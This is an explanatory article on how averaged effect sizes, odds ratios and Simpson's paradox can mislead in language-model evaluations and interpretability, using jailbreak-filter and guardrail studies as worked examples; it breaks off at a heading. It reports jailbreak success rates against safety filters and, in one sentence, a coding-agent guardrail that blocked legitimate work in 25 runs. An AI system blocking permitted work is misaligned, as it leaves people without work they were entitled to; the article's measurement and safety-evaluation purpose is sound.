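# When averaged effect sizes mislead in model evaluations and interpretability

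## Effects, scales and averages

Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, by giving them many prompts and scoring the answers. To find the effect of a change, such as a new safety filter, a reworded question or an alteration inside the network, they compare the scores with and without it and usually report a single average difference. Developers rely on these averages to judge safeguards, as do researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. But an average can have the wrong size for most of the prompts or the wrong sign for some of them, and occasionally it doesn't match the effect on any prompt. Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem in clinical trials for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

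Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports one such average. The company had built a filter that screens both the user's input and the model's output. It generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts, which try to get round a model's safety training, and tested them on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filter. The filter reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

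The two percentages don't show how the filter affects any single prompt among the 10,000. Every prompt might get past the filter 4.4% of the time, in which case an attacker who keeps retrying any of them will soon succeed. Or 440 prompts might get through every time and the other 9,560 never, in which case retrying is useless and the attacker has to find one of the 440. The average is the same in both cases. In a public trial of the filter that month, four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This suggests that some prompts succeed much more than 4.4% of the time, though luck may account for part of the result because the trial included more than 300,000 chats.

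The percentages limit how many prompts could have changed outcome. Assuming each prompt was run once with the filter and once without, there were 8,600 successes without it and 440 with it, so between 8,160 and 8,600 prompts went from success to failure. Up to 440 could have gone from failure to success. A filter that only blocks answers cannot make a model more harmful, but the model samples its answers at random and may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

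Every such percentage also depends on a rule for scoring answers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much of a system's refusal behavior is due to its guardrail, used one judge for harm and another for refusal. Of 5,000 responses, 259 were scored as both harmful and refusals, because the model refused and then partly answered. The rate of harmful answers is therefore not one minus the refusal rate. The definitions below take the scoring rule as fixed.

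### Probability, odds and logits

The probability p of an outcome on a prompt is the share of runs that would end in that outcome if one repeated the run indefinitely. The odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 (1 to 99) | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 (1 to 9) | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

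Log-odds are symmetric around a probability of 0.5 and stretch both ends of the probability scale. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but raises 0.99 only to 0.9986. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which an increase from 99% to 99.9999% is 9.22 units of log-odds but less than one percentage point.

Language models work on something close to this scale. Before producing the next token (a word or a piece of a word), a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The divisor is the same for all tokens, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A standard test sentence runs "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk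 to", and the right continuation is "Mary". On sentences of this type, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 in favour of the right name. A difference of 3.5 makes the right name roughly 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

A logit difference compares two tokens, whereas log-odds compare one outcome with all the others. If "Mary" has probability 0.33 and "John" 0.01, the logit difference is 3.5, but the log-odds of "Mary" are negative because the probability of any other token is 0.67. The two quantities are equal only when the probabilities of the two tokens sum to 1.

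### Effect measures

An effect measure is a formula that compares two outcomes. Here, p₀ is the probability of the outcome without the change and p₁ is the probability with it. Epidemiologists call either one a risk, even when the outcome is welcome. Most of the literature uses three measures, shown here for p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.5.

| Effect measure | Formula | From 0.1 to 0.5 | Value for no effect |
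|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 5 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1−p₁)] / [p₀/(1−p₀)] | 9 | 1 |

The logarithm of the odds ratio is just the difference in log-odds, in this case 0 − (−2.20) = 2.20.

Whether an effect looks large depends on how it is measured. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a textbook for health and social scientists, imagine an outcome that occurs in 3 people in a million with treatment and 1 in a million without. The risk ratio is 3, meaning the outcome is three times as likely with treatment, while the risk difference is 0.000002. Multiplying that difference by the number of cases treated gives the number of extra outcomes, which would be 200 for a service that handles a hundred million requests.

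Ratios also depend on which outcome one counts. Anthropic's filter cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, a factor of almost 20, but failed jailbreaks rose from 14% to 95.6%, a factor of less than 7. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) traces this complaint about ratios to a 1958 article by Sheps on whether doctors should count failures or successes. Swapping the outcomes changes only the sign of the risk difference and turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal.

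### Conditional effects, marginal effects and the target mix

A per-prompt effect is the change in an outcome on one prompt. It is one kind of conditional effect, which is the effect within a single prompt or one group of prompts or users. A marginal effect is a comparison of two average outcomes over the whole set, one with the intervention and one without it. Anthropic's 86% and 4.4% are such averages, so any comparison of them is marginal.

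Heterogeneity is variation in conditional effects beyond sampling noise. Whether it is present depends on the measure. Colnet and colleagues use data on blood-pressure drugs and strokes over five years. Without treatment, 15 in 1,000 patients at mild risk and 200 in 1,000 at moderate risk would have a stroke. The drugs multiply the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so the effect is uniform on the ratio scale. On the difference scale, it is −0.006 in the mild-risk group and −0.080 in the moderate-risk group, more than thirteen times as large.

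The average risk difference therefore depends on who is in the population. With equal numbers from each group, it is −0.043. If only one patient in ten is at moderate risk, it shrinks to −0.013, although the drugs work the same as before in each group. The target mix is the set of proportions to which a conclusion is meant to apply. For language models, these are proportions of prompts, tasks or users. Anthropic's 10,000 prompts were all attacks, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations with an unfiltered Claude end in harm.

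Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies the idea to SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks from multiple code repositories. Two leading systems solved 79.2% and 78.8% of 500 tasks, a gap of two tasks. That comparison holds for the benchmark's mix of repositories, some of which contribute far more tasks than others. To compare the systems on another mix, one computes each system's success rate in every repository, multiplies it by that repository's share of the new mix, and adds the results. This procedure, called direct standardization, works only if both systems have attempted tasks in every repository in the new mix. Changing the mix can change the size of a gap and sometimes reverse it.

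### Patients and prompts

Hernán and Robins define a causal effect on one person as a difference between that person's outcomes with and without the treatment. Their example is a family of twenty Greek gods awaiting heart transplants. Ten would die if all twenty received transplants, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. We know both outcomes for each god only because the example is invented. A real patient either gets the heart or does not, and nobody observes the other outcome. In a crossover trial, a patient receives both treatments in turn, but this recovers the individual effect only under strong assumptions, including that no effect carries over from the first period to the second.

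With a language model, researchers can directly estimate the filter's effect on an individual prompt. They can run the model on the prompt, clear the conversation and run it again with the filter on, as often as the budget allows. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) contrasts this repeated sampling with medicine, where one cannot undo a treatment to draw another sample.

The estimates are still noisy. Wang separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because the questions are a sample from a larger population. The total variance is the sum of the two, and repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise. On a prompt where the probability is near one half, ten runs in each condition give a difference with a standard error of about 0.22, which is close to useless. A hundred runs in each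 condition reduce it to 0.07. Comparing two models on the same questions also makes the average difference more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach conventional significance if the analysis ignores the pairing, but by only 2 to 4 points if it uses the pairing and averages over repeated runs.

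Comparing runs case by case can reveal effects that an average hides. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for coding agents, which are models that carry out software tasks on their own. Three reviewers compared 300 guarded runs with the unguarded baseline. The guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and introduced one that was absent from the baseline in seven. In another 25, it blocked legitimate work without harming safety. Subtracting safety losses from safety gains gives a good net result of 122 runs, but readers couldn't tell from that figure alone that the guardrail had made seven runs less safe.

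The advantage over medicine has limits. As *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains, an offline benchmark compares models on prompts, but an A/B test on live traffic compares them on users, and a user who has spent a month with one model is about as hard to reset as a patient. A different problem arises when the change is in the input. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a patient's sex affects a model's medical advice. The prompt could convey it through a pronoun, a first name or an explicit statement, and the model's advice may differ depending on which is used. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that the effect of such a variable is not uniquely defined until the researcher fixes the wording or shows that it makes no difference. Hernán and Robins raise the same problem for transplants performed by surgeons of unequal skill.

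### Changes inside the network

In interpretability, researchers usually change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between prompt and answer. Activation patching replaces some of them with activations from another input. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves one layer's activations, inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that layer carries information about the landmark, at least for prompts of this kind.

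Ablation, a cruder method, removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activations with zeros (zero ablation) or with their average over a dataset (mean ablation). The researcher then checks what stops working.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers think produces a specified behaviour. They test this by ablating or patching everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the result matches the full model's behaviour.

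A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for instance towards agreeing with the user. They commonly compute it by averaging differences in activations between contrasting prompts, so the vector is already an average before they measure its effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that the vector's direction stabilises with fewer samples on those where steering works well.

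### The three choices behind an average

Anyone who reports an average effect has chosen a scale, a set of weights, and whether to average before or after comparing, often by accepting the software's defaults.

The choice of scale affects how large an effect looks, even in a small, simple dataset. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested another filter on 720 harmful prompts. The model answered 527 of them without the filter and 17 with it. The filter therefore cut the answer rate by 70.8 percentage points, or 96.8% in relative terms, and divided the odds of an answer by about 113. In interpretability, the scale can change which component looks important. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched GPT-2 XL, the last token of a sentence's subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

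Researchers who average across test sets usually weight each set by its number of prompts, without stating that they do. The 720 prompts in the Jev study came from two collections, and the unfiltered model answered 67% of the 520 in AdvBench but 89% of the 200 in XSTest's unsafe half. The average is 73% if the prompts are pooled and 78% if the collections count equally. Neither is the rate for any real population of users. The choice of weights does not always matter much. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, under three weightings: equal weight per subject, weight by number of questions, and double weight for scientific and quantitative subjects. The best model's lead over the next varied between 9.8 and 10.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

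Averaging before or after comparing gives the same risk difference, because the difference of averages equals the average of the differences, but it can give different ratios. Suppose a filter lowers the chance of a harmful answer from 0.02 to 0.01 on one prompt and from 0.80 to 0.72 on another. The per-prompt risk ratios are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.41 without the filter and 0.365 with it, a ratio of 0.89. This second method weights each prompt's ratio by its original risk, so the second prompt gets nearly all the weight. An odds ratio computed from averaged probabilities can even fall outside the range of the per-prompt odds ratios.

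## Non-collapsibility of odds ratios

Suppose researchers add a jailbreak prefix to every prompt in a test set and measure how often the model then gives a harmful answer. The set contains two equally common families of prompts. In the first, the prefix raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.1 to 0.5, and in the second from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Prompts | Rate without prefix | Rate with prefix | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
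|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Second family | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.33 | 5.44 |

The risk difference is 0.4 in every row. The odds ratio is 9 in each family, because the prefix raises the odds from 1/9 to 1 in the first and from 1 to 9 in the second. Over the whole set, the average rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the odds rise from 3/7 to 7/3 and the odds ratio is only 49/9, or about 5.44. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the table contains exact probabilities. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility and have known about it since at least the 1970s (Didelez and Stensrud, 2021, *On the logic of collapsibility for causal effect measures*).

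### Weights that work and weights that don't

The formal definition concerns weighted averages. Divide a population into groups, and let mᵥ be the effect in group v and m the marginal effect. The effect measure is collapsible if, for any such division and any probabilities within the groups, there are weights wᵥ with

m = Σ wᵥmᵥ, where every wᵥ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵥ = 1.

The weights may differ between datasets. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2017) derives the weights each measure needs.

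For the risk difference, the weights are the groups' shares of the population, because averaging the groups' differences gives the same result as averaging the risks first and then subtracting. Colnet and colleagues call a measure with this property directly collapsible.

The overall risk ratio is a weighted average of the groups' risk ratios, with weights proportional to sᵥp₀ᵥ, where sᵥ is the group's share of the population and p₀ᵥ is its baseline risk. Multiplying sᵥp₀ᵥ by the group's risk ratio, p₁ᵥ/p₀ᵥ, cancels the baseline risk and leaves sᵥp₁ᵥ, so the weighted average equals the ratio of the overall average risks. Each weight is the group's share of the harmful answers that the model gives without the prefix. In the example, the first family accounts for one sixth of those answers and the second for five sixths, so the overall risk ratio is (1/6) × 5 + (5/6) × 1.8 = 2.33. Weighting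 the two families equally would give 3.4, which is too high. For the risk ratio of harmless answers, the weights are instead 9/14 and 5/14, because harmless answers are distributed differently across the families.

The odds ratio is not collapsible, because any weighted average of 9 and 9 is 9, while the marginal odds ratio is 5.44. One counterexample is enough, since the definition requires weights to exist in every case. Huitfeldt and colleagues give another, a drug trial in which the odds ratio is 3 among men and 3 among women but 2.8 in the two sexes together.

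Equivalently, the marginal value of a collapsible measure always lies within the range of its conditional values. The marginal odds ratio can fall outside that range, but often doesn't. In the stroke data from the previous section, the odds ratio is 0.60 for patients at mild risk, 0.55 for those at moderate risk and 0.57 overall, so a reader who saw only that table would have no reason to suspect a problem.

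### The curve behind the gap

The cause is easiest to see on a graph where each family is a point, with its rate without the prefix on the horizontal axis and its rate with the prefix on the vertical axis. Points with a risk difference of 0.4 lie on a straight line parallel to the diagonal, and points with a given risk ratio lie on a straight line through the origin. Points with an odds ratio of 9 lie on the curve p₁ = 9p₀/(1 + 8p₀), which bows upwards between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

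The average of two points lies on the straight segment between them. Averaging two points on a straight line therefore gives another point on that line, and the measure keeps its value. If both points are on the curve, their average falls below it. For example, at a baseline rate of 0.3 the curve is at 0.79, but the average of the two families is at 0.7. *Rothman diagrams* (2025) uses this geometry to show that when all groups have the same odds ratio, the overall odds ratio is closer to 1, unless the population has only one group or the shared odds ratio is 1.

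The same thing happens on the log-odds scale. The prefix raises the log-odds by 2.20 in both families, from −2.20 to 0 in the first and from 0 to 2.20 in the second. The average log-odds therefore rise from −1.10 to 1.10, which correspond to probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. But the average probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, because the logistic function, which converts log-odds into probabilities, flattens towards both ends and so reduces the influence of extreme log-odds on the average. The log-odds of these average probabilities are −0.85 and 0.85, a difference of only 1.69.

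### Confounding plays no part

Confounding distorts a comparison when the two sides differ in something else that affects the outcome. That can't happen here, because the same prompts run with and without the prefix. Didelez and Stensrud stress that non-collapsibility is a separate problem, which comes from the mathematics of the odds ratio and would remain in a perfect randomized trial of any size.

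Confounding can also make the overall odds ratio match the odds ratio within each family. Suppose a researcher tests the prefix on the balanced set but takes the baseline from an older run, in which 73.5% of the prompts came from the first family. The baseline rate is then 0.206 instead of 0.3, and the overall odds ratio is 9.0, the same as in each family. A researcher who checked for confounding by comparing these odds ratios would miss it. The comparison is still unfair because the older run had a smaller share of the prompts that the model tends to answer. The correct marginal odds ratio is still 5.44. In other cases, unequal mixes can reverse the direction of an effect, which is Simpson's paradox.

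Epidemiologists check for confounding by comparing an odds ratio before and after adjusting for a variable, and treat a change as evidence that the variable was a confounder. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Defining, Quantifying, and Interpreting "Noncollapsibility" in Epidemiologic Studies of Measures of "Effect"*, warn against this practice because adjusting for a strong cause of the outcome changes the odds ratio even when that cause is perfectly balanced across exposure groups.

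### How large the gap is

Whitcomb and Naimi also calculated how much difference this makes in less contrived cases. In the table below, a quarter of the population has a risk factor unrelated to the exposure, and the baseline risk for everyone else is 10%.

| Odds ratio of the risk factor | Overall odds ratio if it is 3 in each group | Overall odds ratio if it is 10 in each group |
|---|---|---|
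| 1.5 | 2.98 | 9.86 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 8.92 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 6.38 |

The gap is negligible unless the groups have very different baselines and the effect is large. It also shrinks when the outcome is rare. With a baseline risk of 1%, an odds ratio of 3 in each group falls only to 2.78 overall, even with the strongest risk factor. Odds nearly equal probabilities when both are small, so the odds ratio behaves much like the risk ratio, which is collapsible.

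At the other extreme, they cite a case in which the risk rises from 1% to 5% in one group and from 95% to 99% in another. The odds ratio is 5.21 in each group but 1.17 in the whole population. This pattern is implausible for a disease, but it would be similar in a test set that mixes prompts a model nearly always refuses with prompts it nearly always answers. In the previous section's test on 720 harmful prompts, the guardrail divided the overall odds of an answer by about 113. If the guardrail had the same odds ratio on every prompt and the prompts had different baselines, it must have divided the odds on each prompt by more than 113.

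The gap can also bias a meta-analysis, in which researchers pool the results of separate trials. Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, imagine three equally large trials of a treatment for lung disease. One enrols only smokers, half of whom develop the disease without treatment. One enrols only non-smokers, whose risk is 12%, and one enrols equal numbers of each. The treatment lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for everyone, but the mixed trial will show a reduction of only 0.425, and a simple average of the three will be 0.475. Researchers usually handle differing results with a random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary from trial to trial. This doesn't remove the bias, because the estimates from mixed trials are always shifted towards no effect.

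Their alternative treats the trials with the lowest and highest baseline risks as pure groups and models every other trial as a mixture of the two. On simulated data, the conventional method estimated a reduction of 0.458 and the new one 0.492, with intervals that overlapped almost entirely. The new method relies on strong assumptions, chiefly that a single binary factor explains all the variation in baseline risk. Campbell and Jansen suspect the bias is usually small compared with sampling error, and suggest looking for it when baselines span more than one or two units of log-odds. A model's success rates on two benchmarks can differ by more than that, since 10% and 90% are 4.4 units apart.

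### An approximation for many items

On a real test set, nearly every item has its own baseline. Analysts often describe this variation with a mixed-effects logistic model:

log-odds of the outcome on item i = α + βx + uᵢ.

Here x is 1 with the change and 0 without it, and uᵢ makes item i easier or harder than the median item. The model assumes that the uᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The coefficient β is the conditional log-odds ratio, the same on every item. The marginal log-odds ratio is approximately

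β / √(1 + 0.346σ²).

The constant 0.346 is the square of 0.588, which is 16√3/(15π). *Designs for generalized linear models with random block effects* (2014) credits the approximation to a 1988 article by Zeger and colleagues, and *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) uses the same conversion. The approximation works because the logistic curve at any log-odds is close to the cumulative normal curve at 0.588 times that log-odds. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normally distributed shifts gives another cumulative normal curve, stretched sideways by a factor of √(1 + 0.588²σ²). On the logistic scale, every coefficient is divided by that factor.

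Researchers often report the variation between items as an intraclass correlation, σ²/(σ² + π²/3), which is the share of the variance in underlying log-odds that lies between items. The next table shows how the marginal odds ratio shrinks as this share grows, with the conditional odds ratio fixed at 9.

| σ | Intraclass correlation | Conditional ÷ marginal coefficient | Marginal odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
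| 0.5 | 0.07 | 1.04 | 8.23 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.16 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.54 | 4.15 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.03 | 2.95 |

With σ = 2 and a median baseline of 0.5, about two thirds of the items have baselines between 0.12 and 0.88. This spread is wide but not unusual for a benchmark whose questions range from easy to hard.

The formula assumes that the uᵢ are normally distributed. For the two prompt families, whose baselines take only two values, it gives a marginal odds ratio of 6.3, but the true value is 5.44. The conversion is exact if the uᵢ instead follow the bridge distribution, which *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) reviews. The averaged model is then also logistic, and all its coefficients shrink by the same factor, the square root of one minus the intraclass correlation.

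The same shrinkage affects any logistic model that leaves out a strong cause of the outcome, including those used in some rankings of language models. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how language models degrade under increasing load, fits a mixed-effects logistic model whose coefficients describe a request of median difficulty. The paper warns that these are not comparable with coefficients for the success rate averaged over all requests. It compares language models on that averaged scale.

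### A worked case: AI peer reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested whether language models can review scientific papers as well as people do. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct criticism was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On an average paper, 60.0% of the criticisms by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the top rating on all three, compared with 48.2% for the paper's best human reviewer. However, GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often (86.2% compared with 92.3%).

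As a check, the researchers fitted mixed-effects logistic models in which each paper has its own baseline. The intraclass correlations were between 0.25 and 0.29, so about a quarter of the variation in log-odds was between papers. According to the formula, the conditional coefficients should be roughly 17 to 21% larger than the marginal ones. With a bridge distribution, the gap would be 16 to 19%. The next table shows this gap for GPT-5.2 relative to the best human reviewer. The last column is calculated directly from the study's raw counts.

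| Criterion | Conditional coefficient | Marginal coefficient implied by the formula | Raw difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.64 | −0.54 | −0.79 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Evidence | 1.17 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

For significance and evidence, the raw difference lies between the conditional and implied marginal coefficients. For correctness it is larger than both, which non-collapsibility alone can't explain. One likely reason is that the raw counts compare different mixes of papers. The researchers limited AI reviews to five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained up to 72, so papers with long human reviews count for much more in the human totals. The choice of weights matters in these data, since the worst-rated human reviewers got top marks on 36.2% of their criticisms if every paper counts equally, but on 29.3% if every criticism does. Chance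 may also contribute, because the gap between the two coefficients is smaller than the conditional coefficient's standard error for all three criteria. The 17 to 21% therefore follows from the model, and the raw counts neither confirm nor refute it.

The distinction matters more when converting the coefficients back to percentages. Kim and colleagues explain how to do this using the model's intercept. For correctness, their method gives 94.6% for the best human reviewer and 90.2% for GPT-5.2, a gap of 4.4 points. These figures are for a paper of median difficulty. Shrinking the intercept and the coefficient with the formula gives 91.9% and 86.8%, a gap of 5.1 points. These percentages are much closer to the averages the researchers observed across papers, 92.3% and 86.2%. Averaging over papers therefore makes the effect smaller in log-odds but larger in percentage points.

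### Standardization

Direct standardization, the reweighting procedure from the previous section, needs no such formula. The researcher uses a fitted model or repeated runs to obtain a probability for every item with and without the change, averages each set of probabilities over the target mix, and then compares the two averages. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that this works for every effect measure, including the odds ratio, because it never averages the effects themselves.

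Applied to the two prompt families, it shows what happens to each measure as the target mix changes.

| Share of second family | Rate without prefix | Rate with prefix | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 3.86 | 7.21 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 2.33 | 5.44 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.4 | 1.87 | 7.21 |
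| 100% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 1.80 | 9.00 |

The marginal odds ratio falls and then rises again, although the prefix does the same thing to each family throughout.

Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, describe two shortcuts that give wrong results. Some health economists take a conditional odds ratio from a trial and apply it to the average risk in their own country. In the example, applying an odds ratio of 9 to an average rate of 0.3 predicts 0.79, but the true rate is 0.7. Others calculate the result for one average patient. For the prompts, an item with average log-odds would go from 0.25 to 0.75, which exaggerates the risk difference by a quarter. Jansen and colleagues recommend predicting outcomes for individuals and averaging only at the end. The prediction model still has to be right, and it can fail in a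 new population if the two populations differ in something the model leaves out.

A researcher can also estimate the marginal odds ratio directly. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) asked clinicians whether a person or an AI had written each case description. The analysis used generalized estimating equations, which model the average response and allow for correlation between answers from the same person. It used these rather than a mixed-effects model because the question was about a randomly selected clinician. The full version of the paper's method cut the odds of an "AI" answer to 0.050 times those for a simple prompt, a 20-fold reduction. The intraclass correlation was only about 0.08, for which the formula implies a conditional odds ratio of roughly 0.043, a 23-fold reduction.

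Didelez and Stensrud distinguish two ideas that researchers often confuse: adjusting for a variable to remove confounding, and conditioning on it to learn the effect within a group. With standardization, a researcher can adjust for prompt family and still report a marginal effect by averaging the predictions over the families.

### Conditional or marginal?

Statisticians disagree about which odds ratio to report and whether to use odds ratios at all. Defenders of the conditional odds ratio point out that doctors treat individuals. The conditional value of 9 applies to both families and stays the same in all five rows of the table above, while the overall value of 5.44 applies to neither and changes with the mix of families.

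They also argue that a measure must be non-collapsible if it is to have the useful property of being able to take the same value at every baseline. A risk difference of 0.4 is impossible for any prompt with a baseline above 0.6, and a risk ratio of 5 is impossible above 0.2. These measures have to vary between prompts, if only to keep probabilities below 1. Log-odds have no such limits, so an odds ratio of 9 is possible at any baseline between 0 and 1. Campbell and Jansen report a related argument for the odds ratio, made by Doi and colleagues in 2022, that one conditional odds ratio can hold across trials with very different baseline risks.

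A measure is collapsible only if each of its values corresponds to a straight line on the graph of p₁ against p₀. If an effect leaves impossible outcomes impossible and certain outcomes certain, its curve must pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the only straight line through both points is the diagonal, where there is no effect. But real interventions don't always leave certain outcomes certain. A filter that catches 95% of harmful answers, whatever the prompt, has a risk ratio of 0.05 at every baseline, including a baseline of 1, and this risk ratio is collapsible. The filter's odds ratio varies from prompt to prompt.

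Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette as an example. One bullet in six chambers multiplies everyone's chance of survival by 5/6, so the survival ratio is the same for everyone. The odds ratio for death, however, is 21 for a person whose risk of death was otherwise 1% and 1.4 for someone whose risk was 50%. They conclude that the risk ratio is the natural measure for some beneficial effects and the survival ratio for some harmful ones. Which measure stays constant therefore depends on how the intervention works, and one has to check it on data.

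A conditional odds ratio is conditional only on the variables in the model. Suppose the second family, whose average rate is 0.5, consists of two equal halves with rates of 0.1 and 0.9. For the prefix to raise the family's average to 0.9 with the same odds ratio on every prompt, that odds ratio would have to be about 37. The family's odds ratio of 9 would then be marginal too, because it averages over the two halves. Jansen and colleagues note that for this reason a conditional odds ratio can fail to carry over to a new population even if the researcher has accounted for every variable that changes the treatment's effect. With a language model, though, one can estimate the odds ratio for each individual prompt, given enough runs.

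Colnet and colleagues favour collapsible measures mainly because they are easier to carry over to a new population. One method reweights the outcome probabilities in each group. It works for any measure but requires data on every variable that affects the outcome and differs between the populations. A second method reweights the group effects and works only for collapsible measures. For the risk difference, it requires data only on the variables that change the effect. *Marginal and conditional summary measures* (2025) notes that with the odds ratio, by contrast, a variable that changes only the baseline can still change the marginal effect.

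A collapsible measure doesn't guarantee that a result will carry over to another population, though. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse collapsibility with transportability. In the stroke example, the risk difference is collapsible but changes with the mix of patients, while one could apply the risk ratio of 0.6 elsewhere without knowing the mix. Jansen and colleagues add that a decision requires the probability of each outcome in the target population, which depends on the same variables whatever measure one uses. The measure only determines how much of that dependence appears in the baseline and how much in the effect. They also note that an odds ratio, unlike a risk difference, always gives a valid probability.

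Another advantage of the odds ratio is that it stays the same when a dataset keeps a larger share of one outcome than the other. If a developer keeps every harmful answer but only a tenth of the harmless ones, 100 runs per condition in the first family would leave 10 harmful and 9 harmless answers without the prefix, and 50 harmful and 5 harmless with it. The risk ratio calculated from these answers is 1.7 instead of 5. The odds ratio is still 9, because discarding the harmless answers multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by ten in both conditions. Epidemiologists have relied on this property for decades in case-control studies, which recruit people with a disease and compare them with people who don't have it.

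In *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies*, Coston and Kennedy (2022) argue for replacing the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root. They show that this makes the odds ratio collapsible. In their example, a treatment has an odds ratio of 1/45 for both women and men. The usual marginal odds ratio is about one and a half times that, while the geometric mean, weighted by each group's share of the population, gives exactly 1/45. But this result depends on redefining the marginal effect, because the geometric mean also has to replace the ordinary average in each condition before one compares them. For the two prompt families, the geometric mean of the odds goes from 1/3 to 3, a ratio of 9. Odds of 1/3 correspond to a probability of 0.25, but the model gives harmful answers to 30% of the prompts in the first condition.

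## Simpson's paradox and the mix of prompts

Non-collapsibility distorts the size of an effect even when both sides of a comparison get the same prompts. If the prompts differ, the overall comparison can also have the wrong sign. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 requests for forbidden content sent to each of two models and counts a failure whenever the model complies. Some requests are direct, and others are adversarial, such as jailbreaks.

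| Requests | Failures of model A | Failures of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 45 of 900 (5%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Adversarial | 60 of 100 (60%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| All | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) | 453 of 1,000 (45.3%) |

Model B fails less often than model A on both kinds of request, yet its overall failure rate is more than four times as high. Both models fail far more often on adversarial requests, which made up nine tenths of B's requests but only one tenth of A's. Direct standardization removes this imbalance by applying the same mix to both models. With equal numbers of each kind, A would fail on 32.5% of requests and B on 26.5%. On A's original mix, B would fail on 7.7%, and on B's original mix, A would fail on 54.5%.

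A smaller imbalance can also make B look worse. If 10% of A's requests are adversarial, B looks worse once more than 16% of its own requests are adversarial. If A receives only direct requests, a little over 4% is enough.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. The raw gap of 34.8 percentage points is about 19 standard errors, so a significance test would strongly support the wrong conclusion. The gap on the equal mix is 6 points, with a standard error of 2.7. This estimate is much less certain because B received only 100 direct requests and A only 100 adversarial ones.

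### Reversals in real data

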